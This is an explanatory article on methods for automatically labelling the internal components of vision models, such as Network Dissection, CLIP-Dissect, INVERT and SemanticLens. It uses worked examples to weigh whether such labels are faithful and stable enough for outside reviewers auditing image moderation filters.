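# Automatic text labels for the components of vision models, and whether they are stable enough for audit

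## What is being labelled, and why would a reviewer of an image filter want labels?

An image filter is software that determines whether a platform or program blocks, removes or blurs a picture, or leaves it out of a dataset. Many filters contain a vision model, a neural network that turns an image's pixels into numbers and those numbers into a verdict. The network has thousands of internal parts, each of which responds more to some images than to others. Since 2017 researchers have built methods that automatically label each part with a word or short phrase. Developers can use these labels to find out what a model has learned. An outside reviewer who uses them to check a filter has a harder job, because the company that runs the filter may dispute the labels.

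In October 2020 a garden shop in St John's, Newfoundland, tried to advertise Walla Walla onion seeds on Facebook with a photograph of onions in a wicker basket. Facebook's automated system rejected the advert as "overtly sexual", according to the BBC's *Why some onions were too sexy for Facebook*. The company restored the advert and apologised for the mistake. The shop's manager guessed that "something about the round shapes" had set the system off. He may well be right, but he had no way to check. The colour of the onions or the way they were piled together could also explain the rejection, and the company did not identify the cause when it apologised.

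Suppose a regulator appoints an outside reviewer and gives them access to the model. The reviewer can run test pictures through the filter and count its mistakes. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) did this for eight classifiers with about 10,000 images. Such a count shows how often a filter errs and on what kind of picture, but not what inside the filter responded to the onions. To learn that, the reviewer has to find the internal parts with unusually high values for the onion photograph and read their labels. If one is labelled "skin", the reviewer has only a lead, because a part can respond strongly to a picture without having caused the block.

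Another weakness of error counts is that people disagree about what counts as an error. The annotators in Qu and colleagues' study had written definitions of eleven unsafe categories, yet their agreement was only 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A reviewer can investigate what a part of the model responds to without first settling whether a picture is indecent.

### From a channel to a label

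A component here is any internal part of a vision model that gives one number per image. The standard example is a channel in a convolutional network, which processes an image in layers. In each layer, the network slides small blocks of learned weights across the image or the previous layer's output. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Each block produces one output map, called a channel, which is a coarse grid whose high values mark where a certain pattern occurred. A typical layer has hundreds of channels.

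A map is still a grid of numbers, but labelling a component requires a single number for each image. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) average the grid in their labelling method, *CLIP-Dissect*, and note that any other rule for reducing the map to one number would also work. The choice of rule can change which image scores higher. Suppose a channel's map has four cells, which hold 0, 0, 8 and 4 for one photograph and 4, 4, 4 and 4 for another. The second photograph has the higher average (4 against 3), but the first has the higher maximum (8 against 4). A channel that responds to one small onion in the corner of a picture therefore looks strong if we use the maximum and weak if we use the average.

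The resulting number is the component's activation for that image. A component "fires" when its activation is high compared with its activations for other images, since the numbers have no natural scale. Channels are the easiest components to picture, but the same definition covers a single neuron, a direction (a weighted sum of many neurons' values) and a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activations as a few active features out of many.

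A component's activation on one photograph says little about what it responds to, so researchers run a large collection of images, called the probing dataset, through the model and record the component's activation for each. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted by the object they show, sometimes together with a second collection. The images with the highest activations are the component's top-activating images, and papers usually print about five of them beside each label. If all five show onions, "onion" looks like a good label, even if the component also responds to light bulbs but the probing dataset contains no pictures of them.

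Many methods choose labels from a vocabulary, a list of candidate words or phrases drawn up in advance. Oikarinen and Weng's default is the 20,000 most common English words. Their method scores every word on the list against the component's activations and assigns the one that scores best. It does this even for a component that fits no word at all, and Oikarinen and Weng observe that not every component corresponds to a clear concept. A label may therefore describe its component poorly, even though it scored higher than the other candidates.

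### How CLIP connects images with words

Many labelling methods measure how well a word matches a set of pictures using CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model that OpenAI released in 2021. One of its two networks, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, or list of numbers. The other, the text encoder, turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings, and each has 768 entries in the version that Qu and colleagues used for their own classifiers.

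The developers trained both encoders together on images with their captions. At each step, the training procedure takes a batch of pairs and measures the similarity between every image and every caption. Four pairs give sixteen similarities, four between an image and its own caption and twelve between an image and another image's caption. The procedure then adjusts the weights of both encoders to raise the four and lower the twelve. After many steps, images and the texts that describe them lie close together in one shared embedding space.

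"Close" here refers to cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0, which means they are at right angles. The lowest possible value is −1. To classify a picture, one embeds it, embeds a list of candidate names, and picks the name with the highest cosine.

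CLIP's training teaches it to score matching image-text pairs higher than mismatched ones, but doesn't set an absolute scale for the scores. A similarity of 0.25 may be high for one phrase and ordinary for another. Anyone who wants a yes or no from CLIP has to set a threshold, perhaps a different one for each phrase, as the builders of one well-known filter did.

### What kinds of image filter are there?

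Some image filters have no learned components to label. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) reports that in 2026 the chat platform wrongly banned these users, many of whom had posted chessboards, game textures and other harmless pictures containing grids. Discord blamed a bug that kept cleared accounts from being restored, but the accounts were originally flagged by matching uploads against known harmful material. The article points to perceptual hashing as the usual technique for this. A program turns the picture grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and records how bright each square is relative to its neighbours. Pictures with similar codes count as a match. A reviewer can see why a chessboard matched by comparing the two codes, without needing labels. Learned filters are harder to inspect, and they come in several designs.

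The oldest of these designs is a convolutional classifier that its developers train from scratch on sorted examples, such as the widely used nudity detector NudeNet. The version that Qu and colleagues tested is built on a convolutional network named Xception and was trained on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images. NudeNet also comes as a detector that draws boxes around body parts and gives each a confidence score. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) still uses that detector to judge generated pictures, and keeps any detection that scores 0.6 or more. Every channel in every layer of a filter like this could be labelled. The final outputs already have names, because the developers chose them. The reviewer wants labels for the earlier layers, where a channel for "round and pale" might feed an output for nudity.

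Other developers start from CLIP's image encoder and train only a small classifier on top. LAION, an organisation that publishes very large image collections, scores its pictures with a detector of this kind. MultiHeaded, another that Qu and colleagues describe, has five small classifiers, one each for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images, and was trained on only 800 labelled pictures. Each classifier is linear, meaning that it multiplies every entry of the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights therefore form a direction in CLIP's space, and that direction is a component that can be labelled. The parts of the encoder can be labelled too, and they will usually explain more of the detector's behaviour, because 800 pictures can teach a classifier how to separate flagged images from the rest but little about what things look like.

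A third group of filters compares the picture's CLIP embedding with a fixed list of vectors that stand for concepts. The best-documented case is the safety checker that accompanies Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. In the library code from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, the checker holds 17 concept vectors and 3 further "special care" vectors, each with its own threshold. For each of the 17 it computes

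score = cosine similarity − threshold + adjustment

and if any score is above zero, the user gets a black image. The adjustment is normally 0. It becomes 0.01 when the picture exceeds the threshold of a special-care vector, and that makes all 17 tests slightly stricter. With an invented threshold of 0.200, a picture at 0.195 would pass on an ordinary day and fail once a special-care vector had matched. Qu and colleagues speak of 20 sensitive concepts, "nude" and "sex" among them, but in the code only 17 can trigger a block.

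The checker returns only a yes or no for each picture and doesn't show which concept matched. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* explains that the developers hid the concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. The developers know the names and could give them to an official reviewer in confidence, so the obstacle is more a matter of policy than of science. But they could not explain why the image encoder placed a basket of onions near one of those concepts, because that depends on the encoder's components, which nobody named.

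LAION also used a similar filter, Q16, which compares each picture with two vectors, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones. Its developer started with the embeddings of two plain sentences describing these categories, but then adjusted the vectors until they best separated the pictures in a database of 2,941 rated images. This difference matters for labelling because the adjusted vectors need not correspond to any sentence. Even the developer has no more specific name for the second vector than "negative", so a reviewer who wants to know what it represents would need a labelling method.

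It is awkward to label a filter built on CLIP with a method that also relies on CLIP. If CLIP places onions too close to nudity, the filter inherits the mistake, and the label may too. The label would then match the filter's verdict because both share CLIP's error. A reviewer would do better to generate the labels with a different model, or at least to check them against people's judgement.

### Filters that read a policy

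The newest filters are vision-language models, which take a picture and text as input and reply in text. The operator supplies the rules in words. Qu and colleagues tried three versions of the instruction on general-purpose models: a bare request to classify the image as safe or unsafe, a request with definitions of the unsafe categories, and one that also told the model to forget its own definition. Later systems are designed around the written policy. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a filter that accepts new categories in its prompt without retraining. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents a filter whose verdict on the same picture changes with the policy it receives.

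In LLaVA, one of the models that Qu and colleagues tested, CLIP's image encoder processes the picture before the language model combines it with the written policy. The encoder's components therefore have the same activations for the onion photograph under a strict policy and a lax one, even if the verdict changes. A reviewer can use labels on the encoder to learn what visual information the filter had. The reviewer would also need labels on components of the language model to learn how the filter applied the policy.

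However, developers often freeze the encoder, leaving it unchanged while they train the rest, as in both kinds of guard compared in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026). One set of labels could then serve every filter that contains the same encoder.

Many of these filters can also give written explanations of their verdicts. SafeVision has one mode that returns only a category and another that adds an explanation, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) recommends its short reasoning traces for audit and policy review. A reviewer may still want evidence from the model's internal components, because the explanation is another output of the model under review and can sound sensible even if the model reached its verdict in some other way. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that the reasoning guard it examined directed almost none of its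 attention to the image at the point of verdict. This gives only limited support for the concern, because attention is an indirect measure of influence and that guard screens the answers of AI assistants as well as requests.

Large platforms may use several designs in sequence. *UNIVID* (2026) describes a video moderation system, now running on its developers' platform, that does a fast first screen using embeddings and then uses two fine-tuned vision-language models to support later decisions. A reviewer of such a system has to find out which stage blocked the picture before labelling anything.

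### Faithfulness and stability

A reviewer needs a label to be faithful, meaning it predicts when the component fires. The label also needs to be stable, meaning it stays the same when somebody repeats the labelling or the training with different images, tools or random seeds.

A label can be stable without being faithful, or faithful without being stable. Suppose a component fires for 40 of 1,000 test photographs, all of pale, round things: onions, eggs, bald heads and, in ten cases, breasts. A labelling method assigns it "breast". The reviewer repeats the procedure with new images and gets "breast" again, perhaps because the vocabulary has no better word. This label is stable, but it accounts for only ten of the 40 photographs. With a richer vocabulary, three runs might yield "round", "sphere" and "globe". Each predicts the 40 photographs about equally well, so each is faithful, but the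 word changes from run to run. How serious that is depends on whether the reviewer compares the words or their meanings.

A stable but unfaithful label is more dangerous for a review than an unstable one, because most people would first check a label by repeating the analysis, and this label would pass. The reviewer would report that the onions had set off a detector for breasts, and the company might look for a fault in the wrong place. An unstable label causes problems later, when the company's engineers rerun the analysis, get a different word and reject the finding.

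Labels can be unstable even in easy cases. Oikarinen and Weng labelled the final outputs of an ImageNet classifier, where the right answer is known because each output has a class name. Using the same 20,000 words, the average similarity in meaning between label and class name was 0.53 when they probed the network with ImageNet photographs and 0.37 when they used CIFAR-100, which has much smaller pictures. The components and the correct names were the same in both runs, so at least some of the labels must have changed with the images.

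## How can a component be matched to words by when it fires?

One way to label a component is to compare two records of the same images. One record holds the component's activation for each image, and the other marks the images that contain a certain concept, such as a dog. If the component fires for most of the dogs and little else, "dog" is a good label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write this as one formula that covers most methods of the kind:

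label = the concept c in the vocabulary with the highest sim(f, c)

Here f is the component's activations on the probing dataset, c is the record of where the concept appears, and sim is a score of how well the two agree. The methods differ in three choices, each of which can change the label: who or what marks the concepts, whether the marks apply to whole images or single pixels, and which score is used.

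### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) started this line of work. Its dataset, Broden, combines several collections of pictures in which people have outlined and named what they saw. It covers nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most concepts, a mask marks the pixels where the concept appears in each picture.

The components in this method are channels, whose output maps also have positions. The program runs every Broden picture through the network and finds the value that a channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. It then enlarges each map to the size of the picture's mask and keeps the region above that value, which is where the channel fires. For every concept it adds up pixels over the whole dataset and computes the intersection over union:

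IoU = pixels in both the firing region and the mask / pixels in at least one of the two

If a channel fires on 200 pixels, the masks for "lamp" cover 300, and 100 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. The channel's label is the concept with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues count the channel as a detector of that concept if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

The IoU cutoff is low, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share about 8% of their area. Yet *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of channels pass it even in ResNet, the most interpretable network in the original comparison. This is partly because the activation threshold fixes the firing region at 0.5% of all positions. If sky covered 10% of all pixels, a channel that fired only inside the sky could score no more than about 0.05. A low IoU can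 therefore mean that the label is wrong, or only that the concept covers far more area than the firing region.

The label also depends on which words Broden contains. For one channel, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the pictures, but they would lead a reviewer to expect different responses to a striped shirt.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single channels are the right components to label. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of one layer, so that each new component was a weighted sum of the old channels. The number of different concepts that the components matched fell by 80%, even though the next layer can undo such a rotation and leave the network's outputs unchanged. This is good evidence that channels are better to label than arbitrary directions. It also means that two filters could produce the same output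 for every picture while one has far fewer labels that a reviewer can use.

### The choice of score can decide the label

IoU is only one possible score. The effect of choosing another is easiest to see by counting whole images instead of pixels. Suppose a component fires for 50 of 1,000 images. Dogs appear in 40 of the 1,000 images, and the component fires for 30 of those. Fur appears in 200 images, and the component fires for 45 of those.

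| Score | What it measures | "dog" | "fur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | images with both, divided by images with at least one | 30/60 = 0.50 | 45/205 = 0.22 |
| Precision | share of the firings in which the concept appears | 30/50 = 0.60 | 45/50 = 0.90 |
| Recall | share of the concept's images for which the component fires | 30/40 = 0.75 | 45/200 = 0.23 |

A method that maximises IoU or recall labels this component "dog", and one that maximises precision labels it "fur". Nearly all the images that make the component fire show fur, but a reviewer who relied on that label would expect it to fire on 200 images, and it doesn't fire on 155 of them. "Dog" predicts the firings much better overall, though 20 of them are on images without a dog.

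The table and the rest of this section use precision and recall as Yan and colleagues define them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) swaps the two definitions, although the same three people wrote both papers, so the terms need checking in each one.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores in two ways, each starting from a concept that described a component correctly. In one test, they deleted half of the concept's marks at random to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other, they added as many false marks as there were true ones to imitate a label that is too broad. A usable score should drop in both tests. Only five did so reliably: IoU, the F1 score (which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision did not drop when the label became too broad. This is a problem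 because people are measuring precision when they judge whether a label fits a component's top-activating images. They don't see the images that fit the label but fail to activate the component.

Plain accuracy, the share of images on which the label is right, is also a poor measure. In the example, "fur" is right on 840 of the 1,000 images, but a label that matched no images would be right on 950, because the component seldom fires.

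Recall, unlike precision, ignores how often a component activates on images without the concept. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) counts a label as confirmed if at least 80% of new images of the concept activate the component. The label "snowy mountain" passed with 95%, although 53% of the images without snowy mountains also activated the component.

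### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Some of the 20 firings without a dog may be responses to cats. Suppose 20 of the images without a dog show cats, and the component fires for 15 of them. "Dog OR cat" then covers 60 images, and the component fires for 45 of these, so the IoU is 45/65 = 0.69, well above that of either word alone.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection to formulas of this kind, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try, so the program uses a beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this step until the formulas reach the maximum length.

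For the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a network that classifies scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single-concept labels to 0.099 with labels of up to ten concepts. Some of that gain is automatic, because a search that allows ten concepts can still choose a single one. But longer labels can also correct a misleading short one. Network Dissection had labelled one channel "bullring". The ten-concept formula added baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places, excluded football fields, and raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17. The channel responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the single concept that fit best.

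Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 channels by hand. They judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they fired for at least some unrelated things. The formula alone doesn't always show whether a channel is polysemantic. For example, the pictures for one channel all contain vertical rails, which Broden has no entry for. The channel's label was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a list of unrelated things without the pictures.

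A beam search can also miss the best formula, because that formula may begin with a concept that scores poorly on its own. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that avoids this. For each partial formula, the program computes an upper limit on the IoU that any extension could reach and a lower limit on what the best extension will reach. If one partial formula can't exceed 0.06 and another is certain to reach 0.07, the program discards the first and all its extensions. When no candidates remain, the best formula found is the best that exists up to the chosen length.

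It is hard to make the limits tight enough to discard much. La Rosa and Gilpin split the pixels into those with exactly one concept and those with several. The program can calculate the effect of AND, OR and AND NOT exactly from simple counts for the first group, and has to estimate it only for the second. With Broden's overlapping concepts, the method takes about 96 minutes per channel, roughly as long as the original beam search, though newer beam searches need about two minutes.

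Beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of the channels in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. Where the formulas differed, the optimal ones raised the ResNet's average score only from 0.073 to 0.077. The difference in wording matters more to a reader. In one case both searches reached the same IoU, but beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" and the exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first formula implies that the channel does not fire for ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no pictures of ball pits in dining rooms to support that claim.

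### Doing without hand-drawn masks

Outlining objects by hand is slow, and it limits the labels to the few datasets that have been outlined. When La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, probed a classifier of bird species with an outlined dataset of everyday scenes, one of the best-matching concepts was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, even though the classifier's training pictures contained no pool tables. A high score shows that a label fits the probing images, but it is little evidence that the label fits the pictures the model was built for.

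La Rosa and Gilpin instead use a segmentation model to draw the masks. The user supplies any list of words and any images, and the model assigns a word to each pixel. If a concept is missing, the user can add it and repeat the search. One channel was labeled "trade name" at first. When La Rosa and Gilpin added "shop" and similar words, the channel's formula used the new words and its IoU rose. However, the masks now contain the segmentation model's mistakes, and for the channels' highest activations, only 56% of the labels agreed with those from human masks.

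Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, drop the masks altogether. Their method, INVERT, needs only to know which concepts each image contains, and so it also works for components that have no map. It does not divide activations into firing and not firing either. Its score is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which can be computed by comparing pairs of images:

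AUC = pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation / all pairs of one image with the concept and one without

Suppose two dog pictures have activations 9 and 4, and three other pictures have 7, 3 and 1. The 9 exceeds all three and the 4 exceeds two, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A component whose activations were unrelated to dogs would score about 0.5.

INVERT also builds formulas with AND, OR and NOT. Without constraints, the search tends to pick one narrow class, because a high AUC is easier to reach with few images. Bykov and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum share of images that the label must cover, and this choice changes the label. For one channel in a ResNet, a low minimum gave "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" with an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1% of the images, the label became a formula about public transport and motor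 vehicles other than cars, and the AUC fell to 0.82. Both labels describe large vehicles, but a reviewer comparing them word by word would find almost nothing in common.

The AUC comes with a significance test, which gives the probability of so large a difference if the component were unrelated to the concept. This helps to weed out labels that fit by accident. But INVERT's vocabulary for ImageNet has 1,473 concepts, so about 74 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance even if the component responded to none of them. Because the method reports the best of these, the threshold should be much stricter than 5%, or the test should be run on images that were not used to choose the label.

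### CLIP-Dissect step by step

INVERT still needs someone to label what each image contains, while CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP for this. CLIP-Dissect first embeds every probing image and every word, then takes the dot product of each image vector with each word vector. This gives a matrix P, whose entry P(i, t) measures how well word t fits image i. With the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 20,000 words, P has a billion entries.

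The component's activations on the same images form a vector with one entry per image, like each column of P. The remaining task is to find the column that best matches this vector.

Cosine similarity would be the obvious score, but Oikarinen and Weng found that it performs poorly here, probably because the many images that barely activate the component have too much influence. They use a score named soft weighted pointwise mutual information (SoftWPMI), which depends on the top 100 images only. To compute it, the program first turns each row of P into probabilities that add up to 1 over all the words:

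p(t | xᵢ) = exp(10 · P(i, t)) / Σₛ exp(10 · P(i, s))

Then it scores word t for component k:

score(t, k) = Σᵢ log[1 + mₖ(i) · (p(t | xᵢ) − 1)] − λ log p(t)

The weight mₖ(i) measures how surely image i belongs among the component's examples. It is 0.998 for the image with the highest activation, falls in equal steps to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all other images. An image with weight 0 contributes log 1 = 0. With a weight of exactly 1, the term would be log p(t | xᵢ), and a single image that did not fit the word at all would rule the word out. Because the weights are below 1, such an image lowers the word's score by at most 6.2 points if it ranks first and 3.5 if it ranks hundredth.

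The last part of the formula corrects for words that fit everything. The program estimates p(t) by averaging, over every component in the layer, how well the word fits that component's top images. It then takes the logarithm. Oikarinen and Weng set λ, the strength of the correction, to 1. Suppose the sum is −200 for "animal" and −210 for "dog", which means "animal" fits the top images slightly better. If log p(t) is −205 for "animal" and −230 for "dog", the scores are 5 and 20, and "dog" gets the label. The correction therefore counters the overly broad labels that precision lets through. How well it works depends on the settings. In the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues, a simpler version of this score passed with some settings and failed with others.

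The method is fast because the matrix that takes the most computation can be reused for every component once CLIP has processed the images and words. Oikarinen and Weng labelled all the channels in five layers of a ResNet-50 in 3 minutes and 50 seconds on one graphics processor. Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware, and compositional explanations took more than 14. This speed makes it practical for a reviewer with limited access to a company's model to repeat the labelling many times with different images and words.

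CLIP-Dissect can assign a word for something that none of the probing images show. When probed with a dataset that contains no birds, it still found the exact species for 22 of the 59 bird outputs of an ImageNet classifier. However, a reviewer can't confirm such a label by looking at the top images, which might show dolphins and dinosaurs when the label is a species of heron.

The method also loses the position information that masks provide. Because it averages each channel's map, it can't distinguish a response to the dog from a response to the lawn behind it. It assigns only one word, however mixed the top images are. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) addresses both problems. It removes irrelevant background from the strongly activating images, clusters what is left, and uses CLIP to find a word for each cluster. A polysemantic component then gets several labels instead of one compromise.

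### Labels for the whole range of activations

Except for INVERT's, all the labels so far rest mainly on a component's highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a component's effect this misses. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image. The top 100 images, which are all that SoftWPMI uses, make up 0.2% of the dataset and accounted for about 1.5% of a channel's total effect. These images matter about seven times as much as average ones, but nearly all of a channel's influence on the model's output comes from other images.

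A component's lower activations can also have a different meaning from its highest ones. One channel's highest activations came from snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and its lower ones from dogs and similar animals. A method that uses only the top images labels the channel a snow detector, which leaves out the dogs. One remedy, from *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), is to divide the range of activations into five bands and find a formula for each. That can produce 15 concepts for one component, which Oikarinen and Weng consider too hard to read.

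They propose a weighted sum instead:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + …

P(c | x) is the probability that concept c appears in image x. It can come from human labels or from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP trained to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or not. SigLIP can therefore give both "dog" and "snow" a high probability in the same picture, whereas in SoftWPMI the probabilities of all the words must sum to 1. Oikarinen and Weng also calibrate SigLIP's scores on labelled ImageNet pictures, so that a score of 0.8 means roughly an 80% chance that the concept is present.

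To find the weights, the program fits the sum to the component's activations on all the training images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a shorter label one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and adds the one that improves the prediction most. It stops when the label has ten concepts or the improvement becomes too small to justify another. This takes about four seconds per component after SigLIP has processed the images.

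With a label of this kind, a reviewer can predict the activation for one disputed picture and see which concept contributes most. Suppose a component's label is 2.0 · skin + 1.2 · round object, and SigLIP gives the onion photograph probabilities of 0.1 for skin and 0.9 for a round object. The predicted activation is 0.20 + 1.08 = 1.28, and most of it comes from the shape. The label "skin" alone, the concept with the larger weight, would have misled the reviewer. These predictions are still rough. On images kept out of the fitting, predicted and actual activations had an average correlation of about 0.4, roughly twice that of single-word labels, so the weighted sum accounts for only about 16% of the variation in a typical component's activation.

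## How is a component placed in a space shared by images and text?

Another way to label a component is to give it a vector in CLIP's embedding space, which represents both pictures and phrases. Anyone can then measure how close the component is to a word, a picture or another component without going back to the probing dataset. The quality of the labels depends on how the vector is built, and also on the gap between pictures and texts in CLIP's space, which is wider than its training would suggest.

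### One vector from thirty pictures

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, build the vector from the images that activate a component most strongly, usually 30. They first crop each image, because the component may have responded to only a small part of it. A program traces the activation back through the layers to the pixels and cuts away the parts that contributed less than 1% as much as the strongest part. This technique does not yet work for vision transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks, so for those models they enlarge the component's activation map and use it to crop the image.

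Cropping can separate components that the previous section's methods would confuse. For example, one component may respond to noses and another to eyes. Both activate on photographs of faces, so their activation records look almost the same, but the crops show noses for one and eyes for the other.

CLIP's image encoder then turns every crop into a vector, and the average of these is the component's vector:

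θ = (F(crop₁) + F(crop₂) + … + F(crop₃₀)) / 30

F stands for the encoder. Averaging keeps what most of the crops share and reduces the effect of anything that appears in only one or two. For the two ResNets that Dreyer and colleagues tested on ImageNet, the labels stopped improving at about 15 to 20 images, so using 30 leaves some margin. For VGG networks, an older design, extra images sometimes made the labels worse. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that VGG components are harder to interpret, in which case more images mostly add noise.

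An average works badly for a polysemantic component. Suppose half the crops show onions, with the vector (1, 0), and half show sailing boats, with the vector (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A word whose vector lies between the two would score higher than "onion" or "boat" but describe neither set of crops. To detect this, SemanticLens sorts the crops into two clusters, adds up the vectors in each and subtracts the cosine between the two sums from 1. The result here is 1, which is a clear warning, while two clusters of onions would give a value near 0. In a study with people recruited online, measures of this kind correlated with human judgements at 0.74 or more.

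### Choosing a label, or none

To label the component, the program embeds each candidate word in a few short phrases, such as "a dog" and "an image of a close-up of dog", and averages the results. It also embeds the same phrases with the word left out. The score is the difference between two cosines:

score = cos(θ, text with the word) − cos(θ, text without the word)

The highest-scoring word becomes the label, unless its score falls below a cutoff, in which case the component gets no label. This improves on methods that always assign the best word on the list, however poorly it fits.

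For any one component, the second cosine is the same for every word, so subtracting it can't change which word comes first. It does affect whether the component gets a label. Suppose the cosines are 0.24 for "onion", 0.23 for "skin" and 0.22 for the phrase with no word. The scores for the two words are then 0.02 and 0.01. Dreyer and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.025 when they counted the concepts in whole networks and 0.01 when they studied how a classifier recognises oxen. This component would be labelled "onion" with a cutoff of 0.01 but would have no label with a cutoff of 0.025. A reviewer who reports how many components have a label, or that none has the label "skin", therefore needs to report the cutoff too.

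Many components can share one label. In the last layer of one ResNet-50, 146 of the 2,048 components received the label "dog". A reviewer can see from the label what these components have in common, but not whether they respond to different breeds, coats or poses. Components with the same label may also have different functions in the model. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a zebra's stripes and a striped fish's may lie close together in the embedding space, while a model that distinguishes the two animals treats their stripes quite differently.

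### Searching the components

The same vectors also let a user search for components by typing a phrase, and the program ranks all the components by the score above. Because it has already computed the component vectors, a new query needs only one more text embedding and a cosine for each component.

Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet-50 for "watermarks" and found components that respond to text printed over photographs, which earlier researchers had come across more or less by chance. A search for "bioluminescence" also found a match. A search for "Hamburg" returned components for harbours and ships, which is a reasonable result but little evidence that the network represents the city itself.

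A reviewer of an image filter could search for "bare skin" or "round pale object" in this way, without listing every suspected concept in advance. However, a search for "nudity" returns ten top-ranked components for any network, even one trained only on images of birds. The subtraction matters more here than in labelling, because the second cosine differs between components and so affects their order. Some components lie close to almost any text, and without the subtraction they would appear near the top of every search.

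The reviewer could also search with a picture, by embedding the onion photograph and looking for the nearest components. This would find components whose top images resemble the onions in CLIP's space, but those components did not necessarily fire for the photograph. To find the ones that did, the reviewer still needs the activations.

### When the average picks up the wrong thing

An average embedding keeps everything that the top images share, including things that don't activate the component. For example, cats often sit in cartons, so many of the top images for a component that responds to cartons may contain a cat. The cat may then dominate the embedding because it seems to be the main subject. Cropping helps only when the two objects are far enough apart to separate.

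The solution is to look at similar pictures that do not activate the component. If it does not fire for cats without cartons, the cat can't be the reason it fires. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use such contrasting images for labelling. Its method, FALCON, compares crops of the top-activating images with a huge collection of captions from the web. According to *CoSy* (2024), it keeps the five captions that CLIP rates as the best match. FALCON extracts concepts from these captions, does the same for images with low activations, and deletes every concept that appears on both lists.

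FALCON either keeps a word or deletes it, so it cannot show that a concept is only partly relevant. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of components met FALCON's conditions for being called explainable. Kalibhat and colleagues therefore turned to groups of components that activate together. This widens coverage but is less useful to a reviewer who wants to know about one particular component.

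Bouanani and colleagues do the subtraction on the vectors instead of the words. For each top-activating image, their program finds the most similar image, by CLIP embedding, among those that activate the component less than average. Call the embedding of the top image p and that of its contrasting partner n, both scaled to length 1. The program computes

v = p − γ (p · n) n

The product p · n measures how much of p points in the direction of n. The strength γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that part to remove.

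Suppose the space has only two directions, carton and cat, at right angles. The top image has the embedding p = 0.6 carton + 0.8 cat, and the contrasting image has the embedding n = cat, so p · n = 0.8.

| Strength γ | Score for "carton" | Score for "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | "cat" |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | "carton" |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | "carton" |

The label switches from "cat" to "carton" at a strength of 0.25. The program repeats this for all 30 pairs and adds up the results, giving more weight to images with higher activations. The weights make the label less sensitive to the number of images. When Bouanani and colleagues increased the number of images from 30 to 100 on a ResNet-50, the quality score fell by 14% for SemanticLens's labels and by 4% for their own.

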